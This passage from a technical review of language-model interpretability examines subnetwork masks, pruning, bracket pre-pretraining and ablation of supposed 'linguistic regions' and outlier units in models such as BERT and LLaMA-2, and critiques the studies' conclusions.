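5. After training, round each gate to 0 or 1 and test the resulting subnetwork on other sentences.

Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it constant. A gate can control a single weight or a whole weight matrix instead of a neuron.

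### Three tasks in BERT

Cao and colleagues tested the mask on part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (finding which word each word depends on, and in what relation) and recognizing named entities such as people and places. They compared it with a one-hidden-layer probe that reads BERT's final output, and with fine-tuning, which adjusts all of BERT's weights.

They also repeated everything on networks with less to find. In one control they reset the encoder, meaning all the layers above the embeddings, to random weights. The embeddings, which supply the starting vector for each token, kept their trained values. In the other control they reset the embeddings as well. The scores are percentages:

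| Task | Network | Mask | Small classifier | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Trained BERT | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Everything reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Parsing | Trained BERT | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Everything reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entities | Trained BERT | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
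| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | Everything reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

On trained BERT, the mask outperformed the small classifier on all three tasks, by about 10 points in parsing. Some of this advantage may come from the mask's ability to change the computation in every layer, since the classifier receives only BERT's final output.

Cao and colleagues also varied the number of gates. With one gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, a mask takes only 72 bits to store, and it still reached what they describe as high accuracy in tagging and parsing. The small classifier's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. But the 72 bits do not include the head, which also learns from the labelled sentences. A mask with every gate open would be an ordinary probe consisting of the head alone, so the result is better evidence of how easily the head can predict the labels from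 BERT's output than of which matrices matter.

To see where each skill lies, they raised λ as far as they could while keeping accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted the attention weights that survived in each layer. The weights for tagging were concentrated lowest in the network, those for parsing higher and those for named entities highest. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer. With a random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the search alone does not produce this order. Judging by the scores at each setting, the 10% limit gave a λ of 25 for tagging and parsing but only 5 for named entities. Because of this difference, the masks can be compared only by where their weights lie and not by how many they keep.

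### Can a mask learn the task by itself?

Choosing gates by gradient descent on labelled examples is a form of training, so a mask might create a skill that the model did not have. The strongest sign of this in the table is the 87.53% for tagging with a reset encoder, only about 6 points below the score on trained BERT. But most of that accuracy is probably possible because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, and the embeddings still identify the word. The trained encoder is needed mainly for words like "run", which can be a noun or a verb.

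Parsing is a better test because it depends on the other words in the sentence. The mask scored 32.55 points higher with the trained encoder than with a reset one, and the small classifier scored 22.56 points higher. Fine-tuning the reset encoder still reached 79.10%, so a mask over neurons learns much less than full training.

Cao and colleagues also conclude that the mask learns less than the small classifier, because it scores "much lower" on random models in parsing and named entities. Their results support this only for named entities with everything reset, where the mask scores 30.83% and the classifier 53.25%. In parsing with a reset encoder, the two methods score about the same, and in tagging the mask scores slightly higher than the classifier on both random models.

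The reset controls show that the scores above the baseline depend on trained weights, but not that trained BERT already had the skill in the form the mask isolates, because a mask may be able to build more out of trained weights than out of random ones. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks adapted an image classifier to new tasks and replaced fine-tuning in language models. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random part-of-speech tags dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, although the tags had nothing to do with language. A trained network thus makes even an arbitrary task easier to learn, so subtracting the score on a reset network does not fully correct for what the mask itself learns.

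A mask with enough gates can learn a great deal even when the weights are random. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) showed that as random image networks grow wider and deeper, the best subnetworks inside them approach the accuracy of trained networks. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) did the same for translation, building each layer by applying a different mask to a single set of random weights. The model reached 29.45 BLEU on one benchmark, and 34.14 with trained embeddings, which was 98% of a small trained transformer's score. These masks could switch individual weights on or off, so they could learn far more than masks with one gate per neuron. A low score on a reset network is therefore evidence only about masks of the same kind, trained on the same task.

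### Masks chosen without linguistic labels

A mask chosen without linguistic labels cannot learn a linguistic task. The pruning experiments by Nikoulina and colleagues have this advantage because they kept whichever weights were largest after ordinary training. The experiments tested the rediscovery hypothesis, the claim that a model trained to predict words finds the regularities that linguists describe. As the hypothesis predicts, linguistic information mostly declined along with performance.

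Nikoulina and colleagues still needed probes to measure that information. They argued that using a probe of fixed size makes comparisons fair, since whatever the probe learns by itself should be the same at every level of pruning. RoBERTa's tagging scores complicate this argument. Accuracy on words that were common in the probe's training data stayed almost constant until 40% of the weights were pruned, while accuracy on rare words fell more. The probe had evidently memorised tags for the common words, which hid part of the damage from pruning.

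The link between performance and linguistic information also weakened among the best models. Among the least damaged versions of CoVe, an LSTM encoder from a translation system, differences in translation performance did not predict any of the four probe scores (p-values from 0.16 to 0.73). Nikoulina and colleagues also trained CoVe with an extra objective that pushed the similarities between nearby words' vectors towards random values. Some of the resulting models translated nearly as well as the best one but had mediocre scores for syntactic structure. This is weak evidence that a model can do without the structure, because the translation system's decoder may have compensated for the damaged encoder.

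A second line of evidence came from removing information and leaving every component in place. Nikoulina and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict, say, parts of speech from BERT's final activations, deleted the directions that the classifier used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat a constant guess. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Their theory says that the harm should grow with ρ, the share of the information in a text that its labels carry:

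| Labels removed | Number of labels | ρ | Increase in BERT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 66 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 17 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 50 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Parts of speech, second corpus | 48 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

The harm grew with ρ, and not simply with the number of labels. BERT's word predictions thus depend on information about parts of speech, which a successful probe alone could not show. But the method does not identify which components supply that information.

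### Separating the parts of an agreement task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested masks by removing the selected subnetwork as well as by isolating it. They trained BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT, from random weights to find the odd one out among four sentences. In one version of the task, three of the sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb. The fourth has either a plural subject, as in "The customers near the dancer is old", or a plural verb, as in "The customer near the dancer are old". The task therefore combines two simpler checks, one on the subject's number and one on the verb's. A network might carry out each check in its own subnetwork, which Lepori and colleagues call structural compositionality, or it might have learned only what correct sentences look like as a whole.

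They froze the trained network and learned a mask for each check. Each gate in a mask was a deterministic sigmoid that became steeper during training until it was effectively either on or off. The mask for the subject check was trained so that the subnetwork it kept could pick out the one sentence with a plural subject, whatever the verb. If the network implements the two checks separately, this subnetwork should catch wrong subjects and miss wrong verbs, and the rest of the network should do the reverse.

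The isolated subnetworks behaved as predicted for subjects and verbs, and in a parallel task on reflexive pronouns such as "himself". The complements showed a statistically significant reverse pattern for subjects, pronouns and the nouns that the pronouns refer to, but not for verbs.

Lepori and colleagues then trained masks on networks with random weights. They again found subnetworks that performed one check and not the other, so testing subnetworks in isolation did not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Removing the subnetworks did, because the complements of the trained and random networks differed significantly for all four checks. In the random versions of BERT-Small, the complement often remained better at the check that the removed subnetwork was supposed to perform. A subnetwork can therefore perform a check in isolation even if the full network does not rely on it.

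The comparison somewhat favours the trained networks, because Lepori and colleagues tuned the mask training only on them. For each trained network and check, they tried 24 settings and chose the one whose complement showed the clearest separation on validation sentences. They then reused those settings for the random networks. The size of the subnetworks also varied widely. For the number of a plural pronoun's antecedent, the masks kept 2–3% of the weights in one network and 36–40% in another trained on the same task from a different random start.

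It is also unclear how much grammar the subnetworks contain. The subject was always the second word of the sentence, so a network could check that word's number without identifying it as the subject. Lepori and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to know whether the two checks were separate, regardless of how each worked.

Networks that started from BERT-Small's pretrained weights yielded separable subnetworks more reliably than those trained from scratch. However, two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn the singular pronoun task, reaching accuracies of around 65%.

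Lepori and colleagues trained each mask to work in isolation and used removal only to choose settings and test the result. More recent researchers have included both isolation and removal in the training objective. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) trains masks over the neurons and heads of OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, to find components that are necessary, sufficient and specific for a single fact in a single task. The same objective could be used for grammar.

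### Masks for unfamiliar sentence structures

A subnetwork can outperform the network that contains it. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) studied whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,000 English sentences, either to translate them into Japanese or to convert them into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the new sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

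Kumon and Yanaka then applied subnetwork probing to the trained networks, with these results on the new sentences:

| Task | Phrase modifies | Full network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the networks contained a solution that their normal output did not reveal. But they trained the masks on sentences with the new structures, which the networks had never seen, so some of the gain may come from what the masks learned. They rely on Cao and colleagues' finding that masks learn little by themselves, although that finding came from a different model with one gate per neuron. Kumon and Yanaka used one gate per weight and kept roughly 50–70% of the weights in every layer, which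 allows an enormous number of possible masks. Still, the masks could not produce just any behaviour, since with the same kind of training they reached only 12.4% on logical formulas with modified subjects.

To find out how the subnetworks worked, Kumon and Yanaka removed syntactic information from the activations of each layer in turn, so that no linear classifier could recover it. When they removed all information about where phrases begin and end, the subnetworks' accuracy on the new sentences fell to almost zero. The subnetworks still translated individual words almost as well as before, so the drop was not simply the result of general damage to the network.

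They then removed only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. A subnetwork that applied the grammatical rule should have failed completely on sentences with such phrases. Accuracy fell, but by much less than when they removed information about all phrase boundaries. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork combined syntactic information with some other method that does not follow the rule. In translation, this other method appeared early. Accuracy with the syntactic information removed hardly changed after the first 200 of the 500 rounds of training, while the intact subnetwork kept improving.

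For modified subjects, however, removing information about phrases that modify subjects lowered the subnetwork's accuracy nearly as much as removing all phrase boundaries, so it seems to have used the relevant structure when it succeeded. Removing information about phrases that modify direct objects raised its accuracy considerably, especially for logical formulas. The subnetwork had apparently relied too heavily on the one position where modifying phrases appeared in the original network's training data.

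## Models trained so that the answer can be checked

Kumon and Yanaka generated their training data themselves, so they knew that their test sentences contained new structures. Nobody can be as sure with BERT, because its training text is too large and varied to list the grammatical rules that fit it. An experimenter who trains a small model on controlled data knows which rules fit and can write test sentences on which those rules give different answers. A subnetwork's answers are then evidence of which rule it follows. The experimenter can also control the order of training, for example by training the model on an artificial language and then on English, and checking whether the heads that handled the artificial language still matter.

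### Two rules for forming a question

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a hierarchical rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary both give the right answer here.

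The rules produce different questions when a relative clause follows the subject. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

All 50,000 questions in the training data fit both rules. In another 50,000 examples, the network only had to copy a statement. Some of these statements had a relative clause after the subject, so the training data included this structure but never a question formed from it. Hierarchical behaviour dropped significantly without the copying examples. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), models consistently favoured the hierarchical rule when every copied statement had a clause embedded in the middle.

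The score is the share of questions that begin with the right auxiliary. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, a network that follows the linear rule scores 0% and one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%. Networks with six layers and eight heads per layer, trained to predict the next word, averaged about 75% over five random starts. This average can mislead because individual networks tend towards one rule or the other. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that 79 networks trained on this task formed two clusters, one linear and one hierarchical. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which used 80 random starts for each setting, also describes a distribution with two peaks.

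### A subnetwork for each rule

To look for the rules inside a network, Ahuja and colleagues froze its weights and trained a gate for each of its 48 heads, using zero ablation for closed gates. They trained the gates on three different sets of data. The results below come from a network that was only 15,000 steps into its training:

| Data for training the gates | Aim | Score where the rules disagree |
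|---|---|---|
| None (full network) | – | 30% |
| Original training data | Low error | 23% |
| 100 sentences that separate the rules | Low error | 100% |
| Both | Low error on the training data, high error on the separating sentences | 0% |

The subnetwork in the last row still answered every ordinary test sentence correctly, so the same weights could support opposite behaviours depending on which heads remained.

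Ahuja and colleagues repeated the search after every 1,000 steps of training. A subnetwork that behaved like the linear rule appeared at about 6,000 steps, and one that behaved like the hierarchical rule appeared at about 9,000, when the full network scored only 5% on the separating sentences. The full network later became mostly hierarchical, but the search could still find the linear subnetwork. Results were similar for two other tasks, changing past-tense sentences to the present and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

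To check that the masks had not created these behaviours, Ahuja and colleagues repeated the three searches on networks with random weights, and all three failed. In a stronger control, they trained new networks with 10,000 extra questions that fit only the hierarchical rule, and the search no longer found a linear subnetwork. Its lowest score across 128 settings was 25%, the same as guessing among the four auxiliaries. When the extra questions fit only the linear rule, the search found no subnetwork that did well on both ordinary and separating sentences. These results are good evidence that the masks depend on what the network learned from its data.

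Kumon and Yanaka saw a related effect when they added training sentences containing hints about the right structure. Their full networks improved by about 40%, and erasing the relevant syntactic information removed nearly all of the gain.

The scores are less conclusive about which rule a subnetwork follows. In every separating sentence, the right auxiliary is the second of two, so a subnetwork that always moved the second one would score 100%. It would fail on ordinary sentences, which is why a subnetwork needs a high score on both kinds. A score of 0% is also ambiguous, because there are four auxiliaries to choose from and the subnetwork may not have chosen the first one in the sentence. The agreement task avoids this ambiguity because it has only two verb forms, and the wrong one always matches the nearest noun.

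Controlled data also rule out only the alternatives the experimenter has thought of. In the tense task, the subject is always the first noun, so a network could match the verb to the first noun and appear to follow the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues suspect this of their encoder-decoder networks, which scored well on the separating sentences but showed little sign of tree structure in their internal computations.

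Finally, a search can fail because the components are too large. With only one head per layer, the search found neither subnetwork on average, although the full networks scored about 70% on the separating sentences. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that six heads allow only 64 masks, compared with about 280 trillion for 48 heads. If one head contributes to both rules, no mask over whole heads can separate them.

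### Heads that predict a rule without carrying it out

Because the correct rule is known, researchers can also check whether a head that seems to track the rule is needed to follow it. Li and colleagues trained 270 very small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fit both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a nesting rule, which also requires that the closing brackets not outnumber the opening ones at any point. In some networks, certain heads reliably distinguished positions that violated the nesting rule from those that did not, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings.

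The researchers then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. On strings that distinguish the two rules, networks became worse at applying the nesting rule if their heads had attended to the violations, but better if their heads had attended to the other positions. The heads that attended to the other positions had therefore interfered with the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. In the question-forming networks, heads that attended to the main auxiliary also predicted hierarchical behaviour, but ablating them changed almost nothing.

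The ablation's effect depended heavily on the test strings. On strings like those in training, the ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so an experimenter who tested only such strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Its effects on these strings also correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on the separating strings.

### From brackets to English

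Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, controlled the order of training instead. They trained Pythia-160M, a small relative of Pythia-1b, first on an artificial language called k-Shuffle Dyck and then on English web text. The first stage is called pre-pretraining. The artificial language consists only of brackets, with 64 types in the main experiments. Every opening bracket needs a matching closing one later, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". Matching brackets resembles connecting a verb to a distant subject, and crossing pairs resemble certain constructions in Swiss German.

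The pruning test had four steps:

1. Train the model on brackets for 500 steps.
2. Learn a mask that removes half of the attention heads while keeping the model as good as possible at predicting brackets.
3. Return to the unpruned model and train it on English for 10,000 steps, or roughly 665 million tokens.
4. Apply the mask from step 2 to the English model, replacing the output of each removed head with its mean.

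Hu and colleagues chose the mask before the model had processed any English, so it cannot have been fitted to English grammar. If the bracket heads had taken on unrelated roles during step 3, keeping them should be no better than keeping any other half of the heads.

The bracket subnetwork predicted English text better and scored higher on BLiMP than both its complement and random masks of the same size (p far below 0.001). It did not match the full model, so the other heads also contribute to the full model's performance on English.

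### Is it a syntactic subnetwork?

Hu and colleagues conclude that the subnetwork mostly implements syntax, because pruning reduced accuracy much more on BLiMP's morphology sets, which make up 27% of the benchmark, than on its syntax and semantics sets. They infer that the heads most important for morphology lie outside the subnetwork.

However, BLiMP classifies subject-verb agreement as morphology, along with agreement between determiners and nouns. Long-distance agreement is one of the dependencies that brackets are supposed to model, so a subnetwork for hierarchical structure should have preserved it. The comparison also groups syntax with semantics, so it cannot show that the subnetwork favours syntax over meaning.

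The difference may partly reflect the starting scores. Before pruning, the model scored between 76% and 92% on the four groups of morphology sets, and between 57% and 78% on the rest. Morphology scores had further to fall before reaching chance, so pruning could produce the same pattern even if it damaged every skill equally.

The bracket training itself also did not consistently improve syntax. Overall BLiMP accuracy was 71.8% with it and 71.0% without it, a difference no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 58.3% on negative polarity items but fell from 70.5% to 68.9% on filler-gap dependencies, which depend heavily on sentence structure. The improvement was clearer in a test of whether the model can repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage.

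The same contrast appears in larger models. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, compared models with and without bracket training at three sizes, from 500 million to 3 billion parameters, and on four mixtures of training text. They called a gain stable if it was larger than its variation over the second half of training. Of the 12 comparisons, 10 showed a stable gain on general benchmarks and 7 on repeating lists, but only one on BLiMP. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another artificial language made training 29% more efficient, but that BLiMP accuracy was 75.5% with it and 75.8% without it.

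Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the ability that transfers is finding a particular item far back in the text. To test whether grammar was needed, they replaced the brackets with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. At 3 billion parameters, the automata raised the average score on general benchmarks by 1.2 points and the BLiMP score by 1.3, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 respectively for brackets. Both tasks require the model to find a specific earlier position. A task that required only remembering which symbols had already appeared lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points.

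Studies of individual components fit this explanation. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found that attention weights mattered most for the transfer. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the current token as randomly initialised models did. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also found that attention layers carried useful information from artificial tasks most consistently, although MLPs worked better for one arithmetic task.

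The pruning test therefore doesn't fully justify the term "syntactic subnetwork". It shows that heads useful for matching brackets remain unusually useful for English. These heads may well help with syntax, but probably because syntax, like much else in language, requires the model to look back to the right word. A more specific test would choose the mask on cellular automata. If that mask preserved BLiMP accuracy equally well, the heads would have no special connection to grammar.

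### A shared core in fine-tuned BERT

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, had less control over the data because they started from a pretrained model, BERT, but they knew of a shortcut that it might learn. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences in MNLI that share many words usually follow from each other, so a model can do well by checking for overlap. This shortcut fails on special test pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

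The researchers trained 12 masks from different random starts to reproduce the fine-tuned model's answers on MNLI with half of its components. The masks could remove heads and whole MLP layers, but they removed only heads. All 12 subnetworks came within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, yet they differed greatly on the special sentences. In one type, the model must judge whether a sentence such as "The actor ran" follows from one such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The subnetworks' accuracy on this type ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the special sentences. Matching the full model on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a subnetwork works the same way.

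The model seems to have added heads to an existing core instead of switching to a different subnetwork. Bhaskar and colleagues found little support for another possible explanation, that the model contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and for the better solution, which compete during training. Nine heads appeared in every subnetwork at both levels of pruning, whereas 12 random subnetworks of the smaller size would be expected to share almost none. The same nine appeared in subnetworks from an earlier point in training, just before the model began to do well on the special sentences. As the model improved on these sentences, the smallest subnetwork that could match its accuracy on them grew.

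Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core, because subnetworks with little else rely on the shortcut. Four of them attend mainly to words that appear in both sentences. But removing core heads from the full model did not remove the shortcut:

| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | Subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
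| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| All three of these core heads | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Without the three heads, the model almost always gave the shortcut's answer to the swapped sentences. The combined drop was 83.1 points, more than the 75.8-point sum of the three separate drops. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that later heads use the core's output to detect when overlap is misleading. The core therefore behaves as a heuristic when few other heads are present, but the full model needs it for the better solution.

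This does not contradict the results on question formation, because Ahuja and colleagues distinguished their subnetworks by behaviour, and two subnetworks can give opposite answers even if they share many heads. The training also differed. BERT was pretrained, so it may have had heads for matching words before fine-tuning. Five of the eight core heads in a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases were also in the MNLI core, which suggests that both models inherited them from pretraining, although the researchers did not test this.

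### Do the findings apply to larger models?

These three groups pruned only models with at most 160 million parameters, and the details vary even among these. In RoBERTa, Bhaskar and colleagues found a core of 11 heads with smaller effects. In GPT-2, removing some of the shared heads improved accuracy on the sentences with "if", while removing others reduced it. They warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalise differently. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, which would make each head's role harder to identify.

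Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets still raised scores on general benchmarks at 7 billion parameters, by an average of 0.6 points. In their longest runs, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, BLiMP accuracy improved in only 4 of 14 comparisons. They did not prune these models, so it is still unknown whether the bracket heads remain important at larger scales.

Large models train on ordinary English rather than deliberately ambiguous text, so their training data includes questions that contradict the linear rule. In the small networks, making such examples about 9% of the training data was enough to prevent a linear subnetwork from forming. A large model may therefore never develop one for questions. Competing subnetworks seem more likely for constructions where the sentences that would separate the rules are rare.

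## Deleting the weights or units ranked as most important for language

In large models, where nobody controls the training text, researchers often score every weight or unit for its importance to language, delete the highest-scoring ones and measure the damage. The damage can be enormous, but it is often unclear whether the deleted parts were specific to language or were needed for the whole network to function. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the boldest claims based on this method, that about 1% of the weights of LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023, form a "core linguistic region".

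### The core linguistic region

Zhang and colleagues continued training LLaMA-2 on Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, with 100,000 text samples for each language. During this training, they scored every weight θ by

importance = |g × θ|

where g is the gradient of the prediction error. This is the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the weight. They added up each weight's scores over the six languages, then set the top 3% of every weight matrix to zero. As controls, they deleted the lowest-scoring 3% or a random 3%. The version with 7 billion parameters had these perplexities:

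| Language | Intact | Top 3% deleted | Random 3% deleted | Lowest 3% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6.8 | 127,208 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Chinese | 8.7 | 295,356 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Italian | 14.9 | 58,909 | 17.3 | 14.9 |
| Vietnamese | 5.8 | 40,127 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Perplexity rose above 40,000 in all 11 languages of the main comparison, and the same happened in the 13-billion-parameter version. Some of these languages, such as Italian and Japanese, had not been used in the scoring. Deleting 1% or 5% of the weights also ruined the model's performance in all 30 languages of the full test.

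Numbers this high suggest that the model lost much more than grammar. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. A model that had lost only its grammar would do far better, because its predictions would still reflect which words are common and which tend to occur together. The damaged model did worse than uniform guessing, so it gave high probabilities to the wrong tokens.

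A retraining experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues deleted the top 1% of weights from the smaller model and then trained it on Chinese text. When they held the deleted weights at zero, 200,000 samples brought Chinese perplexity back to 6.2, but English perplexity was still about 5,300. When they let the deleted weights change, just 2,000 Chinese samples restored both Chinese (6.1) and English (14.4, close to normal). They infer that the region encodes a competence all languages share. But 2,000 samples of Chinese could hardly have taught the model English again, so its knowledge of English must have survived in the other weights, and the deleted weights must have supplied something the model needed to use that knowledge.

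A year earlier, the same group had located the core region differently. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) chose the weights that changed least while LLaMA-2 trained on the six languages, reasoning that rules common to all human languages should not need to change. Disturbing 1% of the weights chosen this way raised Chinese perplexity to 71,138, while disturbing the 1% that had changed most left it at 6.8. However, they described change as a percentage of a weight's original value. A large weight has to move further to change by the same percentage, so this criterion probably favours large weights.

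### Outlier dimensions and super weights

The high-scoring weights lay along particular rows and columns of the weight matrices, which correspond to coordinates, or dimensions, of the vectors that the matrices process. In the 13-billion-parameter model, deleting the rows and columns of the highest-scoring dimension raised perplexity from about 5.9 to 5,218, and deleting those of the top three raised it to 37,344. Deleting those of three random dimensions raised it only to about 6.0.

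Altering dimensions 2100 and 4743 did far more damage than altering the others. Zhang and colleagues identify both as outlier dimensions, which have much larger activations than other dimensions. Earlier researchers had found such dimensions in many transformers. Zhang and colleagues then changed the single weight in layer 1 that scales dimension 2100 of the layer's input. Resetting it to its value before training raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224. Multiplying it by 4 raised perplexity to 258, and the model continued "Fudan University is located in" with gibberish. The same change to the weight for dimension 4200 did no harm, and the model correctly answered "Shanghai". Researchers often call a single weight with this much influence a super weight.

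The rest of the network probably works only while the outlier dimension stays within its usual range, whatever the text is about. One weight out of 13 billion cannot store the grammar of 30 languages, and multiplying the weight ruined the output even though it removed no information from the network.

The importance score also tends to select outliers because of how gradients are calculated. When a matrix multiplies an input vector, the gradient for each weight is the input value it multiplies times the error signal at its output. If one input value is 20 times as large as the others, the gradients of all the weights that multiply it are also about 20 times as large, other things being equal. The score then selects a whole column of the matrix, even if those weights have no special connection to language.

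Zhang and colleagues considered this possibility and repeated the deletions while sparing the two outlier dimensions. Deleting five top dimensions from the larger model gave these perplexities, compared with about 5.9 for the intact model:

| Matrices | Outliers deleted too | Outliers spared |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 41,841 | 591 |
| Attention only | 33.5 | 29.8 |
| MLP only | 32,573 | 8.1 |

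They conclude that the other dimensions in the region are also critical, and the results partly support this. A perplexity of 591 still indicates severe damage, and deleting ten dimensions from both kinds of matrix raised perplexity to 513,998 even with the outliers spared, while deleting ten random dimensions raised it to 7.0 at most. But in the MLP matrices, where single deletions did the most harm, sparing the outliers prevented nearly all of the damage. The check also spared only two dimensions, so others with unusually large activations may have caused some of the remaining damage.

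Even a region without outliers might not be specific to language. Hanna and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues never checked whether the deletions harm language selectively, so the region may support the model's abilities in general. This would be hard to check after so much damage, because a model that produces gibberish will fail any test it must answer in words.

### Regions for single languages

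Zhang and colleagues found better evidence of regions that serve one language. To find the Russian region, they took the top 1% of weights for Russian and left out any that also ranked at the top or bottom for any of the other five languages. Deleting this region raised the smaller model's perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 on Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 on Ukrainian, but by less than 10% on the other nine languages. Deleting the regions of the other five languages had similarly selective effects.

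The selection procedure excluded outliers that matter for every language, so they cannot explain this pattern. But the result does not show that the region contains grammar, because Russian and Ukrainian also share most of their alphabet and many words.

A larger drop in accuracy on an Arabic exam may reflect a shift toward answering "A" rather than a loss of Arabic. On multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was not "A", deleting the Arabic region reduced accuracy from 25.6% to 1.5%, while deleting the Vietnamese region left it at 26.7%. Deleting the Arabic region also raised the average probability of answering "A" from 0.36 to 0.64, and a model that nearly always answers "A" scores close to zero on these questions however much Arabic it understands.

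### A localiser from brain imaging

Another way to choose units is to compare their activity on two kinds of input. Neuroscientists do this with a functional localiser, a short experiment that finds the brain areas involved in a particular ability. To locate language areas, they record brain activity while people read sentences and lists of made-up words, then select the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences.

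AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the materials of one such experiment: 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded every coordinate of the residual stream after each layer and counted each one as a unit. LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, for a total of 131,072 units. They ranked the units by a Welch t-statistic:

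t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) ÷ √(variance on sentences ÷ 240 + variance on non-words ÷ 240)

The means and variances refer to the size of the unit's activation. A unit with a high t responds reliably more strongly to sentences. The researchers called a model's top-ranked units its language network and set them to zero in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. For comparison, they also zeroed three random sets of the same size, drawn from the remaining units.

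Ablating only 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8 (Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation). Random ablation had an effect size of 0.1. One of the benchmarks was BLiMP:

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% ablated | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 81.1% | 56.3% | 51.6% | 72.2% |
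| LLaMA-2-13B | 84.8% | 81.4% | 51.4% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.4% | 75.4% | 61.9% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 83.4% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 81.6% |
| Average of all ten | 82.7% | 71.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |

The selected units also resembled human language areas in some respects. They responded most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words or to sentences with made-up content words, and only weakly to arithmetic and computer code. Small sets of them predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did, but the advantage was not significant for sets of 1% of the model's units, the largest that the researchers ablated.

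### Language units or outliers?

Hanna and colleagues argue that outliers, units with very large activations, could also explain these results. Such units can easily show large differences between two kinds of input, and setting them to zero would ruin the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

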